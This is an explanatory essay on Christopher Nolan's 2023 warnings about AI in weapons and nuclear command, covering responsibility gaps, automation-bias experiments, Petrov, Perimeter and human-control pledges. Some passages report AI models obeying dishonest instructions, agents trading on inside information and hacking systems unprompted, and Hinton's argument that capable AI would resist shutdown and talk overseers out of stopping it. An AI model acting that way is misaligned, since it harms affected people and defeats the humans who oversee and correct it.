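# Christopher Nolan's warnings about AI in weapons and nuclear systems

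## What did Nolan say about AI, weapons and nuclear arms?

In the summer of 2023, the British-American film director Christopher Nolan warned that artificial intelligence would enter weapons systems and end up in charge of nuclear arms. He was promoting *Oppenheimer*, his film about the physicist who led the design of the first atomic bomb. He worried less about the machines than about the people who build and use them. He feared that these people would speak of AI systems as separate agents, and so escape blame for what the systems do.

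Nolan adapted *Oppenheimer*, which took about $1 billion at the box office, from *American Prometheus*, a biography by Kai Bird and Martin J. Sherwin. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme behind the atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The bombs killed as many as 200,000 people, according to an estimate from WHQR (2024), a North Carolina public radio station that rebroadcast one of Nolan's interviews. After the war Oppenheimer argued for arms control and opposed the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission revoked his security clearance in 1954, calling him a security risk. Mecklin (2023), who interviewed Nolan for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, holds that Oppenheimer lost his clearance because he opposed the hydrogen bomb, not because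 he was disloyal. The US energy secretary reversed the decision in December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death and seven months before the film opened.

Nolan spoke loosely of "AI" and "weapons systems", and four terms help clarify what he might have meant. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Decision support is software that proposes targets, assessments or options for a person to accept or reject. Nuclear command and control means the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. A system has a human in the loop if it cannot take a given step, such as firing, until a person approves it.

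### The WIRED interview

Nolan set out most of his argument in a June 2023 interview with Maria Streshinsky of the technology magazine WIRED. ChatGPT had been public for about seven months, and the amount of newspaper coverage it received irritated him. He said the problems AI would create in weapons systems had been "very apparent for a lot of years", according to a report in the film trade paper Variety quoted in Slashdot's *Christopher Nolan Says AI Dangers Have Been 'Apparent For Years'*. He complained that few journalists had bothered with the subject until a chatbot could write an article for a local newspaper. This was a little unfair, since the press gave wide coverage to a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signed. But the complaint does show that Nolan was worried about AI in weapons before chatbots made AI fashionable.

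Nolan then said, "I identify the danger as the abdication of responsibility," as quoted in The FPS Review's *Christopher Nolan Thinks People Are Going to Blame AI for Everything*. He based this on how companies already talk about algorithms. A firm might let software choose which posts to promote, then blame the algorithm when the choice does harm, even though people wrote the software and chose to use it. Thiessen's *Christopher Nolan Reveals His Thoughts On The Dangers Of AI* quotes him as saying that companies had used algorithms, "and now AI, as a means of evading responsibility for their actions".

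AI makes the excuse more persuasive because people believe it is far more powerful than a ranking formula. Nolan argued that anyone who endorses the view that AI is all-powerful also endorses the view that it can relieve people of responsibility for their actions, including military ones. In his view, people attribute godlike qualities to the technology and then excuse themselves. If Nolan is right, people who warn that machines will soon be beyond anyone's control are giving the machines' owners an excuse in advance.

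Nolan's remedy was to keep thinking of AI as a tool and to hold the people who use it responsible for how they use it. He warned against giving AI the legal status of a person, as the law had done for corporations. A corporation can owe money and lose lawsuits in its own name, which often shields its owners from liability. If an AI system could be liable in the same way, the people behind it might gain a similar shield.

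Nolan also criticized inventors who ask governments to regulate them, calling such requests disingenuous. He did not say that every such request was a fraud or that rules were useless. His criticism fits the rest of his argument, because an inventor who asks for regulation and keeps building passes part of the responsibility to legislators, who probably understand the technology less well.

Despite these warnings, Nolan told WIRED that he was optimistic about AI and that it could be "a very powerful tool for us". Looper's *Christopher Nolan Argues That AI Could Be A Powerful Tool For Filmmakers* focused on these remarks. In the same conversation he called himself an "old analog fusty filmmaker", as /Film noted, and gave an example of a good use of technology: a stunt performer can wear thicker, more visible wires if someone paints them out of the picture afterwards. The software makes the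 stunt safer, and it is still clear who ordered it.

### The New York panel

Nolan made the nuclear claim on 15 July 2023, at a discussion after a preview of *Oppenheimer* in New York. Chuck Todd, then host of NBC's political programme *Meet the Press*, moderated. Nolan appeared with Kai Bird, the physicists Carlo Rovelli and Kip Thorne, and Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, which is still a nuclear weapons laboratory. NBC planned to air excerpts the next morning, on the anniversary of the Trinity test, the first explosion of an atomic bomb.

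Euronews (2023) quoted the key passage from Variety's transcription. Nolan criticized companies that had bandied about the word "algorithm" over the previous 15 years without knowing what it means in any mathematical sense. He said people in his own business used the word because they did not want to take responsibility for whatever the algorithm did. He found that possibility "terrifying" when applied to AI, because AI systems would go into "defensive infrastructure" and would be "in charge of nuclear weapons". He said that people had to answer for what they did with their tools, and that "we're doomed" if we say that AI is a separate entity from the person "wielding, programming, putting that AI to use".

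Nolan gave the nuclear warning in New York to illustrate a complaint about corporate excuses, a context that headlines tended to omit. His theory, formed by watching film and technology companies, was about how organisations avoid blame, not about nuclear command. He chose nuclear weapons as the example where that habit would do the most damage.

Quartz, the business news site, published a second version of the passage, in which AI systems go into "the defense infrastructure" and "ultimately they'll be charged with nuclear weapons". The first difference, "defense" instead of "defensive", is probably due to mishearing. "Defensive infrastructure" could mean only the systems that detect or intercept an attack, such as early-warning radar and missile defence, whereas "defense infrastructure" in American usage covers the whole military. Weiss's *AI Innovators Are in the Middle of Their Own "Oppenheimer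 Moment"*, written for SYFY WIRE, which attended the panel, also has "defense". That wording fits what Nolan had told WIRED about weapons systems in general.

Variety's "in charge of" and Quartz's "charged with" differ more in meaning. A machine in charge of nuclear weapons decides whether to use them, with no human in the loop, while a machine charged with nuclear weapons has been given a job by somebody, which might be as modest as sorting sensor data for officers who then make up their own minds. Much more would therefore have to happen for the prediction to come true in Variety's wording than in Quartz's. Variety's wording is safer to use because Weiss also describes Nolan's fear as one of machines "put in charge of nuclear stockpiles", and because Quartz was careless about the panel's date. It gave 17 July, a Monday, but a photo caption in CGTN's *Director Chris Nolan warns of AI reaching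 its 'Oppenheimer moment'* (2023) gives 15 July, and NBCUniversal News Group's *Exclusive Interviews with Sens. Tammy Duckworth & Dan Sullivan This Sunday* (2023) had announced the panel for the Saturday.

The choice matters much less for the argument about blame, because the sentence about doom follows either way. Weiss's transcription is more helpful here because it opens with a condition: "If we allow people to say that that's a separate entity". The doom Nolan described depends on the public accepting an excuse, which it can refuse to do, and not just on AI entering the military.

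The two halves of the passage are somewhat inconsistent. Nolan wanted AI described as a tool, which can't be in charge of anything, yet he said AI systems would be "in charge of nuclear weapons", using the language of agency he was objecting to. The most charitable reading is that he was describing an arrangement in which people might hand a decision to software, and insisting that handing it over would itself be a human act. Quartz's "charged with" may be a faulty transcription, but it expresses that idea better.

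### The strikes and the "Oppenheimer moment"

When the panel met, Hollywood's writers had been on strike since May, and the actors had joined them that week. The Writers Guild of America wanted to stop studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts. Nolan said the labour disputes and the questions about AI all came from the same source, the need for whoever innovates with technology to "maintain accountability", as Euronews quoted him. By that rule, a studio that replaces a writer with a program is responsible for that decision and cannot attribute it to the technology.

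The analogy with film studios is weaker for nuclear weapons. A union can strike against a studio or bargain with it after the first bad decision, but a nuclear war would leave very little time or means to hold anyone to account. Accountability can therefore only work beforehand, by making the people who would install such a system expect to answer for it. Nolan did not spell this out, but his insistence on stopping the excuse before anyone has used it suggests that he understood this.

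Nolan presented the film as an aid to this kind of forethought. He told the panel that leading AI researchers "literally refer to this" as their Oppenheimer moment, and look to the physicist's story to ask what responsibilities scientists have when they develop technologies with unintended consequences. He did not name the researchers. He said much the same to NPR, the American public radio network, in an interview that Michigan Public (2023) carried that August.

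The phrase "Oppenheimer moment" is older than the film. Quartz traced its first use about AI to a keynote titled "The Oppenheimer Moment", which the American software engineer Alan Cooper gave in Australia in February 2018. Cooper meant the moment "when you realize that your best intentions were subverted", such as when a designer who is not racist finds that their algorithm might be. This is a rather gentle use of the name, since Oppenheimer knew he was making a weapon and his government used it as one. Nolan's use is closer to the history because it concerns makers' responsibilities before they release something as well as their feelings afterwards.

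Todd asked whether the leading figures of Silicon Valley really understood what they were doing. According to Weiss, Nolan replied, "They say that they do and that's helpful," and added that it was at least part of the conversation. His tone in New York was milder than a month earlier, when he had called the inventors' appeals for regulation disingenuous. The two remarks are compatible, since he could doubt the inventors' motives and still be glad they had raised the subject. He also said that Oppenheimer's story offered no easy answers but could serve as a cautionary tale and show where some of the responsibilities lie.

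### Did he call AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons?

Nolan told WIRED that the atomic bomb is in a class of its own among dangerous technologies. Some headlines reported nearly the opposite, that he had said AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The bomb frightened him long before AI did. As a boy in Britain in the early 1980s, he was sure he would die in a nuclear holocaust.

The confusion probably comes from a different claim that Nolan made that July, about control. He said that it is "reassuringly difficult" to build a nuclear weapon, and he did not think the same was true of AI. AceShowbiz's *Christopher Nolan Thinks Controlling AI Is Much Harder Than Controlling Nuclear Weapons* reported this correctly, but a hurried headline writer could easily turn "harder to control" into "more dangerous", which is a separate claim. In the New York warning, the catastrophe is still a nuclear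 one, and AI becomes as dangerous as the bomb only because somebody has connected the two.

### From the award to *The Odyssey*

In November 2023 Nolan took the subject to Washington, where the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group whose founders include Oppenheimer, gave him an award. He spent part of the visit at the White House and on Capitol Hill. On stage he "briefly jousted" with Todd Young, a Republican senator, over the regulation of AI, according to *Christopher Nolan on the Promise and Peril of Technology* (2023), an interview from The Atlantic. He had spent the summer telling film audiences and reporters that people must answer for their tools, and was now speaking with some of the people who could write that into law.

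By the time his next film, *The Odyssey*, opened in July 2026, he was also president of the Directors Guild of America, the union that bargains for film directors. On that press tour, he spoke about AI mostly in relation to film-making. Lindsay (2026), in *Christopher Nolan Says AI Is Hitting at 'Exactly the Wrong Time'*, reported his view that AI had reached film-making at a bad moment, with young audiences rejecting it.

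The best-known remark of the tour came in an interview with Hugo Travers, a French journalist who runs the YouTube channel HugoDécrypte. Travers brought up the Trojan horse, the gift with Greek soldiers hidden inside, and asked whether people might welcome AI into their lives before they learn its dangers. Nolan laughed and said that everybody knows the Greeks are inside this horse, because it is transparent, a horse made of glass. *《奧德賽》導演諾蘭談AI* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, also has him saying that he had never seen a technology advance so fast and meet such general suspicion. He pointed to the young people who coined the term "AI slop" for low-quality generated content. He thought their scepticism was healthy and wanted people to apply it to the motives of the companies offering AI as well as to the technology.

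That last point continues a concern from 2023, when he was already focusing on the people who profit from AI. But he had since come to think better of the public. In New York he feared that people would believe AI was a separate, all-powerful machine. Three years later he saw them refusing to be impressed, at least by generated video. People can reject generated video much more easily than a classified weapons programme they can't see.

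Reports of the tour quote Nolan on cinema, slop and trust, but not on weapons. ETtoday noted that he did not say what he considered AI's greatest threat. Others made the nuclear connection. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear risk, treats the new film as a sequel of sorts to *Oppenheimer* because Nolan's Odysseus, unlike Homer's, is haunted by the horse he devised. *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), published by the technology site TechRadar at the end of that month, used his "Oppenheimer moment" line about AI from 2023.

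## Does using AI let people escape responsibility?

Nolan's warning about responsibility is easier to test as a series of steps. He gave the fullest version to Streshinsky (2023), in *The Apocalyptic Optimism of Christopher Nolan*, the WIRED interview, and it runs roughly like this:

1. AI is a tool.
2. People who use a tool are responsible for what they do with it.
3. Describing AI as an all-powerful agent makes it look as though the machine did the harm and its user did not.
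4. People who expect the machine to take the blame will be less careful.
5. So the description is itself dangerous, whatever the machine can do.

Nolan never quite stated the fourth step, but he needs it. Without it, the argument shows only that some guilty people will go free, which is unjust but doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. He supported the first step by contrasting AI with nuclear fission. The physicists of the 1940s told their government that splitting the atom was a fact of nature that somebody was bound to discover. Nolan told Streshinsky that it would be very hard to say the same of AI, which people design and build.

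Nolan conflated his prediction that people will use AI to evade blame with the moral claim that nobody should let them. Even if the prediction is true, the moral claim could be wrong in some cases. For example, someone who refuses blame isn't evading it if the machine did something no one could have foreseen or prevented.

### Can there be harm with nobody to blame?

Moral philosophy and criminal law share the principle that people are responsible only for what they could sufficiently control. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is not to blame for the crash if she drove carefully and had the car checked regularly. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias applied the principle to machines that keep learning while in use, whose behaviour changes in ways their designers and owners can't easily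 predict. If such a machine does harm, Matthias argued, these people may have had too little control to deserve blame, and it makes little sense to blame the machine. He called this a responsibility gap.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. He imagined an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The bombing is not a malfunction but the result of something like a calculation that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asked whom a court should try when an AI does it.

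Sparrow began with the programmer. A negligent programmer would deserve blame, but the programmer may not have been negligent. The makers may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the buyer accepted the risk. If the system learns from experience, it can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compared blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

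Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepted this for weapons that are merely inaccurate. But he thought a truly autonomous weapon chooses its targets, so the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it. In his view, punishing the commander becomes less fair as the machine makes more of the choices.

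The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argued that blaming someone means treating them as a fit subject for punishment, and that punishment has to make its subject suffer. Dismantling a robot would punish it only if it could suffer in a way that might move people to pity. A robot like that would be a moral person, so sending it into battle in place of a soldier would just put one person in danger instead of another. Sparrow compared the robots he expected to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but don't understand enough to answer for what they do.

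Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because killing people when nobody will answer for their deaths treats them like vermin. He concluded that it is wrong to deploy such weapons. On this view, a general who deploys one is to blame for that decision, even if nobody can fairly be blamed for a particular bombing.

Whether AI creates a responsibility gap depends largely on how independent the machine is. Sparrow was imagining systems with something like beliefs and desires of their own, and he thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery. His artillery example shows that unpredictability alone doesn't create a gap, because a commander who knowingly takes a risk remains responsible for the result. A gap arises only if the machine's choices are so much its own that the people who sent it can't fairly be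 held responsible for them.

Several philosophers argue that people can still be held responsible for what autonomous weapons do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command solves Sparrow's problem because it already spreads responsibility over many people. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. This answers much of Sparrow's worry about fairness, since the person has agreed to the risk. It could also produce a willing scapegoat, whose resignation satisfies the public while the people who made the careless decisions keep their jobs. In Kneer and Christen's summary, Sven Nyholm points out that supervisors sometimes have to answer for their subordinates, and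 sees no reason to exempt those who supervise machines. Kneer and Christen also count Johannes Himmelreich and Daniel Tigard among the sceptics about responsibility gaps.

### The moral crumple zone

Nolan feared that powerful people would use AI to escape responsibility. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worried about who would take the blame instead. She used the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which the human operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failures, including blame that belongs higher up, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator gets too much blame rather than too little, which is the reverse of Nolan's worry. But the people higher up can still escape responsibility, because blaming a junior employee can excuse them as well as blaming a machine can.

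In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented civil cases, such as one in which scammers used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. The jurors divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide it again. In 27% to 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim. That range is very wide, and civil suits are very different from wars, but the result suggests that a court can reject the excuse that the machine did it and still let the company off lightly.

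### An invented example: 100 targets in an hour

In a hypothetical case, targeting software proposes 100 targets in an hour, and 10 of them are wrong, such as family homes that the software has classified as command posts. This is decision support with a human in the loop, because a single officer must approve every target, with 36 seconds for each.

The developer found the 10% error rate in testing and printed it in the manual. It could have made the software show the evidence against each target as well as the evidence for it, or refused to sell the product for use at this speed. The buyer, a defence ministry, read the manual and accepted the error rate. It could have demanded better software or written a speed limit into the contract.

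The commander knew the error rate too, and knew how many people were checking. If a proper check takes five minutes, one officer can check 12 targets an hour, so checking all 100 targets would take one officer more than eight hours, or nine officers an hour. The commander could have ordered either, but wanted one officer to check 100 targets an hour.

The officer knew only what was on the screen. Each target was 90% likely to be right, so each approval looked reasonable on its own, but approving all 100 meant ten strikes on family homes. The officer didn't have time to find the ten mistakes. They could have refused to work at that speed, though doing so would probably have hurt their career.

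There is no responsibility gap here. Nobody knew which targets were wrong, but three of the four parties knew roughly how many would be, and each of them could have changed the arrangement. The officer had the least knowledge and the least power, yet an investigator would find the officer's name on every approval. Everyone else could point out that a human made the final decision. This case has at least four people behind the AI, though Nolan's New York remark about the person behind it sounds as if there were only one. The rule that users answer for their tools doesn't settle how to divide the blame among the people involved.

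The case would be closer to the one Matthias had in mind if the software made mistakes 1% of the time in testing, then kept learning in the field until its error rate rose to 10% without anyone noticing. The developer, the buyer and the commander would all have a better excuse. But one of them would have decided to let the software keep learning without new tests, and would have to defend that decision.

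Sparrow saw in 2007 that human approval would not remove the problem. He described a fighter pilot whose computer interprets the radar data and marks other aircraft as friend or foe. He asked whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the computer is wrong and the pilot shoots.

### Do people behave worse when a machine does the work?

The best evidence for Nolan's prediction comes from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), a series of experiments on cheating published in *Nature*. Participants rolled a die in private ten times and reported each number. A reported 1 earned one cent, and a reported 6 earned six cents. In the first study, some of the 597 participants had to let a machine report for them, and they instructed it in different ways.

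About 95% of people who reported their own rolls were honest. Honesty fell to about 75% among those who had to write an explicit rule for the machine, such as what to report after rolling a 2, and to about 50% among those who chose a set of example data to train it on. The last group turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15% were honest. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results were very similar among those who did.

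People were more likely to ask for the dishonest act the less explicitly they had to describe it. The commander in the invented example can similarly demand 100 targets an hour without having to ask for ten mistaken ones.

However, vague instructions seem to matter more than whether the agent is a machine, and superiors gave conveniently vague orders long before computers existed. When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they asked human agents to cheat on the die rolls about as often as they asked AI models. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, they asked for slightly more cheating from the models, telling them to declare 83% of income on average, compared with 85% for human agents.

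The machines carried out dishonest orders much more often than people did. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four AI models, all since superseded, carried out roughly 60% of such instructions in the tax game and 95% in the die game. An army that replaces subordinates with software might therefore lose some people who would have refused an unlawful order, although explicit prohibitions made the models comply less often.

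### Do other people accept the excuse?

Nolan's prediction also requires people to believe the machine is to blame, and the evidence for that is weaker. Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's bombing scenario into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. A human piloted the aircraft in half the stories, and an AI piloted it in the rest. In all three countries, people held the general who sent the aircraft more responsible when the pilot was an AI. They also held the AI itself morally responsible, which Sparrow had assumed most people would find absurd.

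Both findings matter for Nolan. People judged the general more harshly for sending a machine than for sending a man. But they still blamed him less than they blamed a human pilot for the same act, and they put part of the blame on a machine that nobody can punish. Kneer and Christen warn that people with bad motives could exploit this. They also cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which superiors escaped more punishment by delegating to machines than by delegating to people.

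Other studies suggest that using an AI does little to shield people from blame. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people judging teams that had made a moral mistake attributed more responsibility to a human who had worked with an AI than to one who had worked with another human. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that people judging a selfish decision shifted slightly less of the responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one, but punished the person who took the advice about equally in both cases.

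So Nolan seems to be more right about the people who give the orders than about the public that judges them. But judging is easier in an experiment, because the researchers tell participants who did what. After a real strike, the armed forces may keep that secret.

### Would the officer notice the mistakes?

An officer who approves a wrong target may not be trying to evade responsibility. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, is usually an honest mistake. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested it on a total of 558 people in two simulations of drone warfare. Each person saw eight pictures in quick succession, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians, and then had to remember which symbol had been on one of them. A robot gave its opinion, and the person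 could reconsider before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, and it had told everyone that it could be wrong. When it disagreed, people changed their minds 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. In the first experiment, their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 54%.

The participants were not soldiers, and the researchers had made the task hard so that people would be unsure of themselves. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a task with clearer answers. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds, then gave them advice from either an AI or a human analyst. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after the AI's advice about 20% of the time. The figure was 16% for those with the most background and 25%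 for those with some, so a little knowledge apparently made people trust the AI more than none did.

Military users may be less likely to follow wrong AI advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds where the AI contradicted a person's first answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Counting only rounds where the AI's advice was wrong, the researchers put the rates at about 8% and 18%.

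That is encouraging, but the study cannot show that military training caused the difference. The cadets also knew more about AI, did better in the practice rounds, and took the test in 2025, three years after the public. Both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. Rejecting good advice can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that their ship's computer had correctly identified as civilian.

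We can't use these percentages to estimate how many mistakes a real targeting officer would miss. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedure. Officers have training and other intelligence to check against, which should help them, but they also work long shifts for superiors who want results. The experiments are better evidence of how approval can fail than of how often it does. Kahn and colleagues add that if an army's procedures tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the senior people who wrote them are at fault. Commanders who know about automation bias and still count a 36-second approval as a safeguard can hardly blame only the officer.

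### Is AI still a tool?

The most serious objection to Nolan's argument is that its first step is out of date. Unlike a hammer, which does nothing until someone picks it up, AI systems now work as agents that make plans and carry them out over many steps. Sometimes they do what no user intended. Köbis and colleagues cite research in which AI agents engaged in insider trading for profit without being told to. Nguyen and colleagues note that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other organisations' computer systems in 2026.

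Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks AI systems are themselves a danger. He left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about it. Hinton argues that gaining more control and avoiding being switched off would help a capable system reach almost any goal, so it has reason to do both, even without malice or a user with bad intentions. If it is also cleverer than the people in charge of it, it may be able to talk them out of stopping it. On this view, Nolan's insistence that AI is only a tool is itself dangerous, because it will lead people to take precautions that suit a tool but are too weak for AI.

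Nolan was suspicious of this kind of talk. He told Streshinsky about an article that described OpenAI's warnings as a sales pitch, since everybody wants a product that is too dangerous to release. But he added that he thought there was a real danger, and a company can profit from a warning even when it is true.

A better reply is that someone still chose to deploy the system. A dog has a mind of its own, but its owner may still have to pay when it bites someone. Nolan could therefore drop the claim that AI is a tool and keep most of his argument. Whoever releases an agent known to act unpredictably is responsible for that risk, and the greater the danger Hinton sees in the agent, the greater their responsibility. People can guard against the machine and also hold its makers to account.

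Sparrow's paper helps explain a limit of this reply. He expected that once one country had weapons that could fight without human oversight, its rivals would feel strong pressure to deploy them too. Each government would still be choosing, but it could plausibly say that refusing would mean losing a war.

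## Is AI being put in charge of nuclear weapons?

The pressure to keep up with rivals is probably greatest in nuclear war, where a government might have only minutes to respond. Even so, no nuclear-armed state says it lets AI decide whether to launch, and there is no public evidence that any does. AI could still influence that decision, because leaders would have to rely on information about the attack from other people and their machines.

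### From warning to launch

Countries differ in the details and keep many of them secret, but a decision to retaliate against a missile attack goes through roughly five steps:

1. Sensors give warning. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars on the ground track the missiles later in flight. AI could spot a faint launch sooner, or recognise a harmless fire that an older program would mistake for one.
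2. Officers assess whether the attack is real and how large it is. AI could combine satellite, radar and intelligence reports into a single picture and estimate what the enemy intends.
3. The leader decides what to do. In the United States the president alone can order a nuclear strike, usually from a set of prepared options. AI could draw up those options or rank them.
4. Officers transmit the order in code. AI could route it around damaged communications or detect an attempt to tamper with it.
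5. Crews check the codes and launch. A machine could replace them without any AI, since the task is to compare codes and turn keys.

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine might take half that. The first two steps use up some of this time, so a president might have less than ten minutes for the third.

The United States has disclosed the most about its use of AI. Admiral Richard Correll heads US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces. He told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it to interpret vast streams of data (Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). Interpreting data best fits the first two steps, though Correll didn't specify any. At a conference in August he described a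 modernisation effort that includes both nuclear command and the integration of AI (Salem, *STRATCOM*). The Pentagon also plans to link its nuclear and conventional command systems, according to Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American campaign group. If it does, a fault in software meant for conventional war could affect nuclear forces too.

Russia is better known for automation than for AI. It is developing a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that Gebara (2026), in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, called autonomous. The word probably means that the vehicle steers itself after people launch it, not that it decides whether to launch. China has disclosed almost nothing about AI in its nuclear command. Nuclear-armed states are consistently reluctant to reveal details of these systems, according to *Global governance of the AI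 nuclear nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. The lack of evidence about Russia and China is therefore only weakly reassuring.

The Americans have described something closer to Quartz's version of Nolan's New York remark than to Variety's. In Quartz's version, AI systems are "charged with" nuclear weapons, while in Variety's they are "in charge of" them.

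### Petrov and Perimeter

A Soviet automated warning system gave a false alarm long before modern AI. On 26 September 1983, a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because he thought the Americans were unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing. The system had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

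Petrov had no power to launch missiles. His job was the second step, assessment, but if he had passed the computer's warning up to leaders who had little time to question it, they might have launched. The episode is better evidence for having someone earlier in the process who is willing to doubt the machine than for requiring a human to make the final decision, which it is often cited to support.

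Two years later the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter, nicknamed the "dead hand". It was designed to let the country retaliate even if an American attack killed the Soviet leaders before they could respond. By most accounts, leaders had to switch it on during a crisis. If it then lost contact with them and its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, it passed the authority to launch to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they flew over. Soviet planners considered a version without the crew but rejected it. Russian officers have since indicated that Perimeter still exists.

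Perimeter may have made a launch in response to a false warning less likely, because a leader who is sure that retaliation will follow a real attack can wait to see whether the warning is false.

### The case for an American "dead hand"

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed that the United States build a dead hand of its own. They argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between detection and impact, and that a president might soon not have enough time to understand an attack, choose a response and get the order out. Their proposed AI-based system would detect an attack and direct the response, using decisions the president had made in advance.

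There is a serious argument for automatic retaliation: it would remove the reason to strike first for an enemy that thinks it can kill the president before any order goes out. Recent experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), suggest that automated nuclear threats may even be more credible than ordinary ones because they leave people less control.

The usual reply is that the United States already keeps missile submarines hidden at sea that would survive a surprise attack, so the president does not have to respond within minutes. Lowther and McGiffin could answer that submarines are of little use if nobody is left to give them orders, but a government can prepare for that by arranging who takes over if the president is killed.

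The proposal also seems riskier than Perimeter. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, which are hard to confuse with something harmless, whereas a system meant to respond before missiles land would have to act on warnings alone. Nuclear attacks are so rare that engineers have little real data for training an AI to recognise one. RSIS points out that a system could do well in simulations and still fail in a real crisis, and that an enemy could tamper with its training data. Jack Shanahan, the general who led the Pentagon's AI centre at the time, broadly supported military AI but said in 2019 that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause. The United States did not adopt the proposal.

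The dead hand is a useful example for Nolan because nobody could plausibly call it a separate agent. If it fired, it would carry out a decision that a president had made earlier, with less information.

### What governments have promised

In April 2023, eleven weeks before Nolan's New York panel, Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House introduced a bill to bar federal spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it. Governments and others have since made promises and demands that cover different parts of the process of using nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists most of them.

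| Date | Who | What people must control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | All actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons | Political commitment |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Affirmed at a meeting, in each government's own account of it |
| December 2024 | US Congress, in section 1638 of its annual defence act | The execution of the president's decision | Law, but only a statement of policy |
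| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI | Not binding |
| May 2026 | United States | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions, "in all cases" | National report |
| May 2026 | Russia | Human judgement must play a "decisive role" in the nuclear field | National report |
| July 2026 | Nobel laureates, in Rome | The final decision to launch | Appeal |

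The first promise is much wider than the second because the word "informing" covers warning and assessment, where Petrov worked, while Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision itself. Section 1638 is narrower in another way. It protects the human actions that carry out the president's order but does not mention the information behind it. The Trump administration's 2026 report uses the wider wording again.

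India and Pakistan have also endorsed human control. China said in November 2025 that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and that relevant weapons systems must stay under human control.

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they would ensure this. None of the nine nuclear-armed states supported it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

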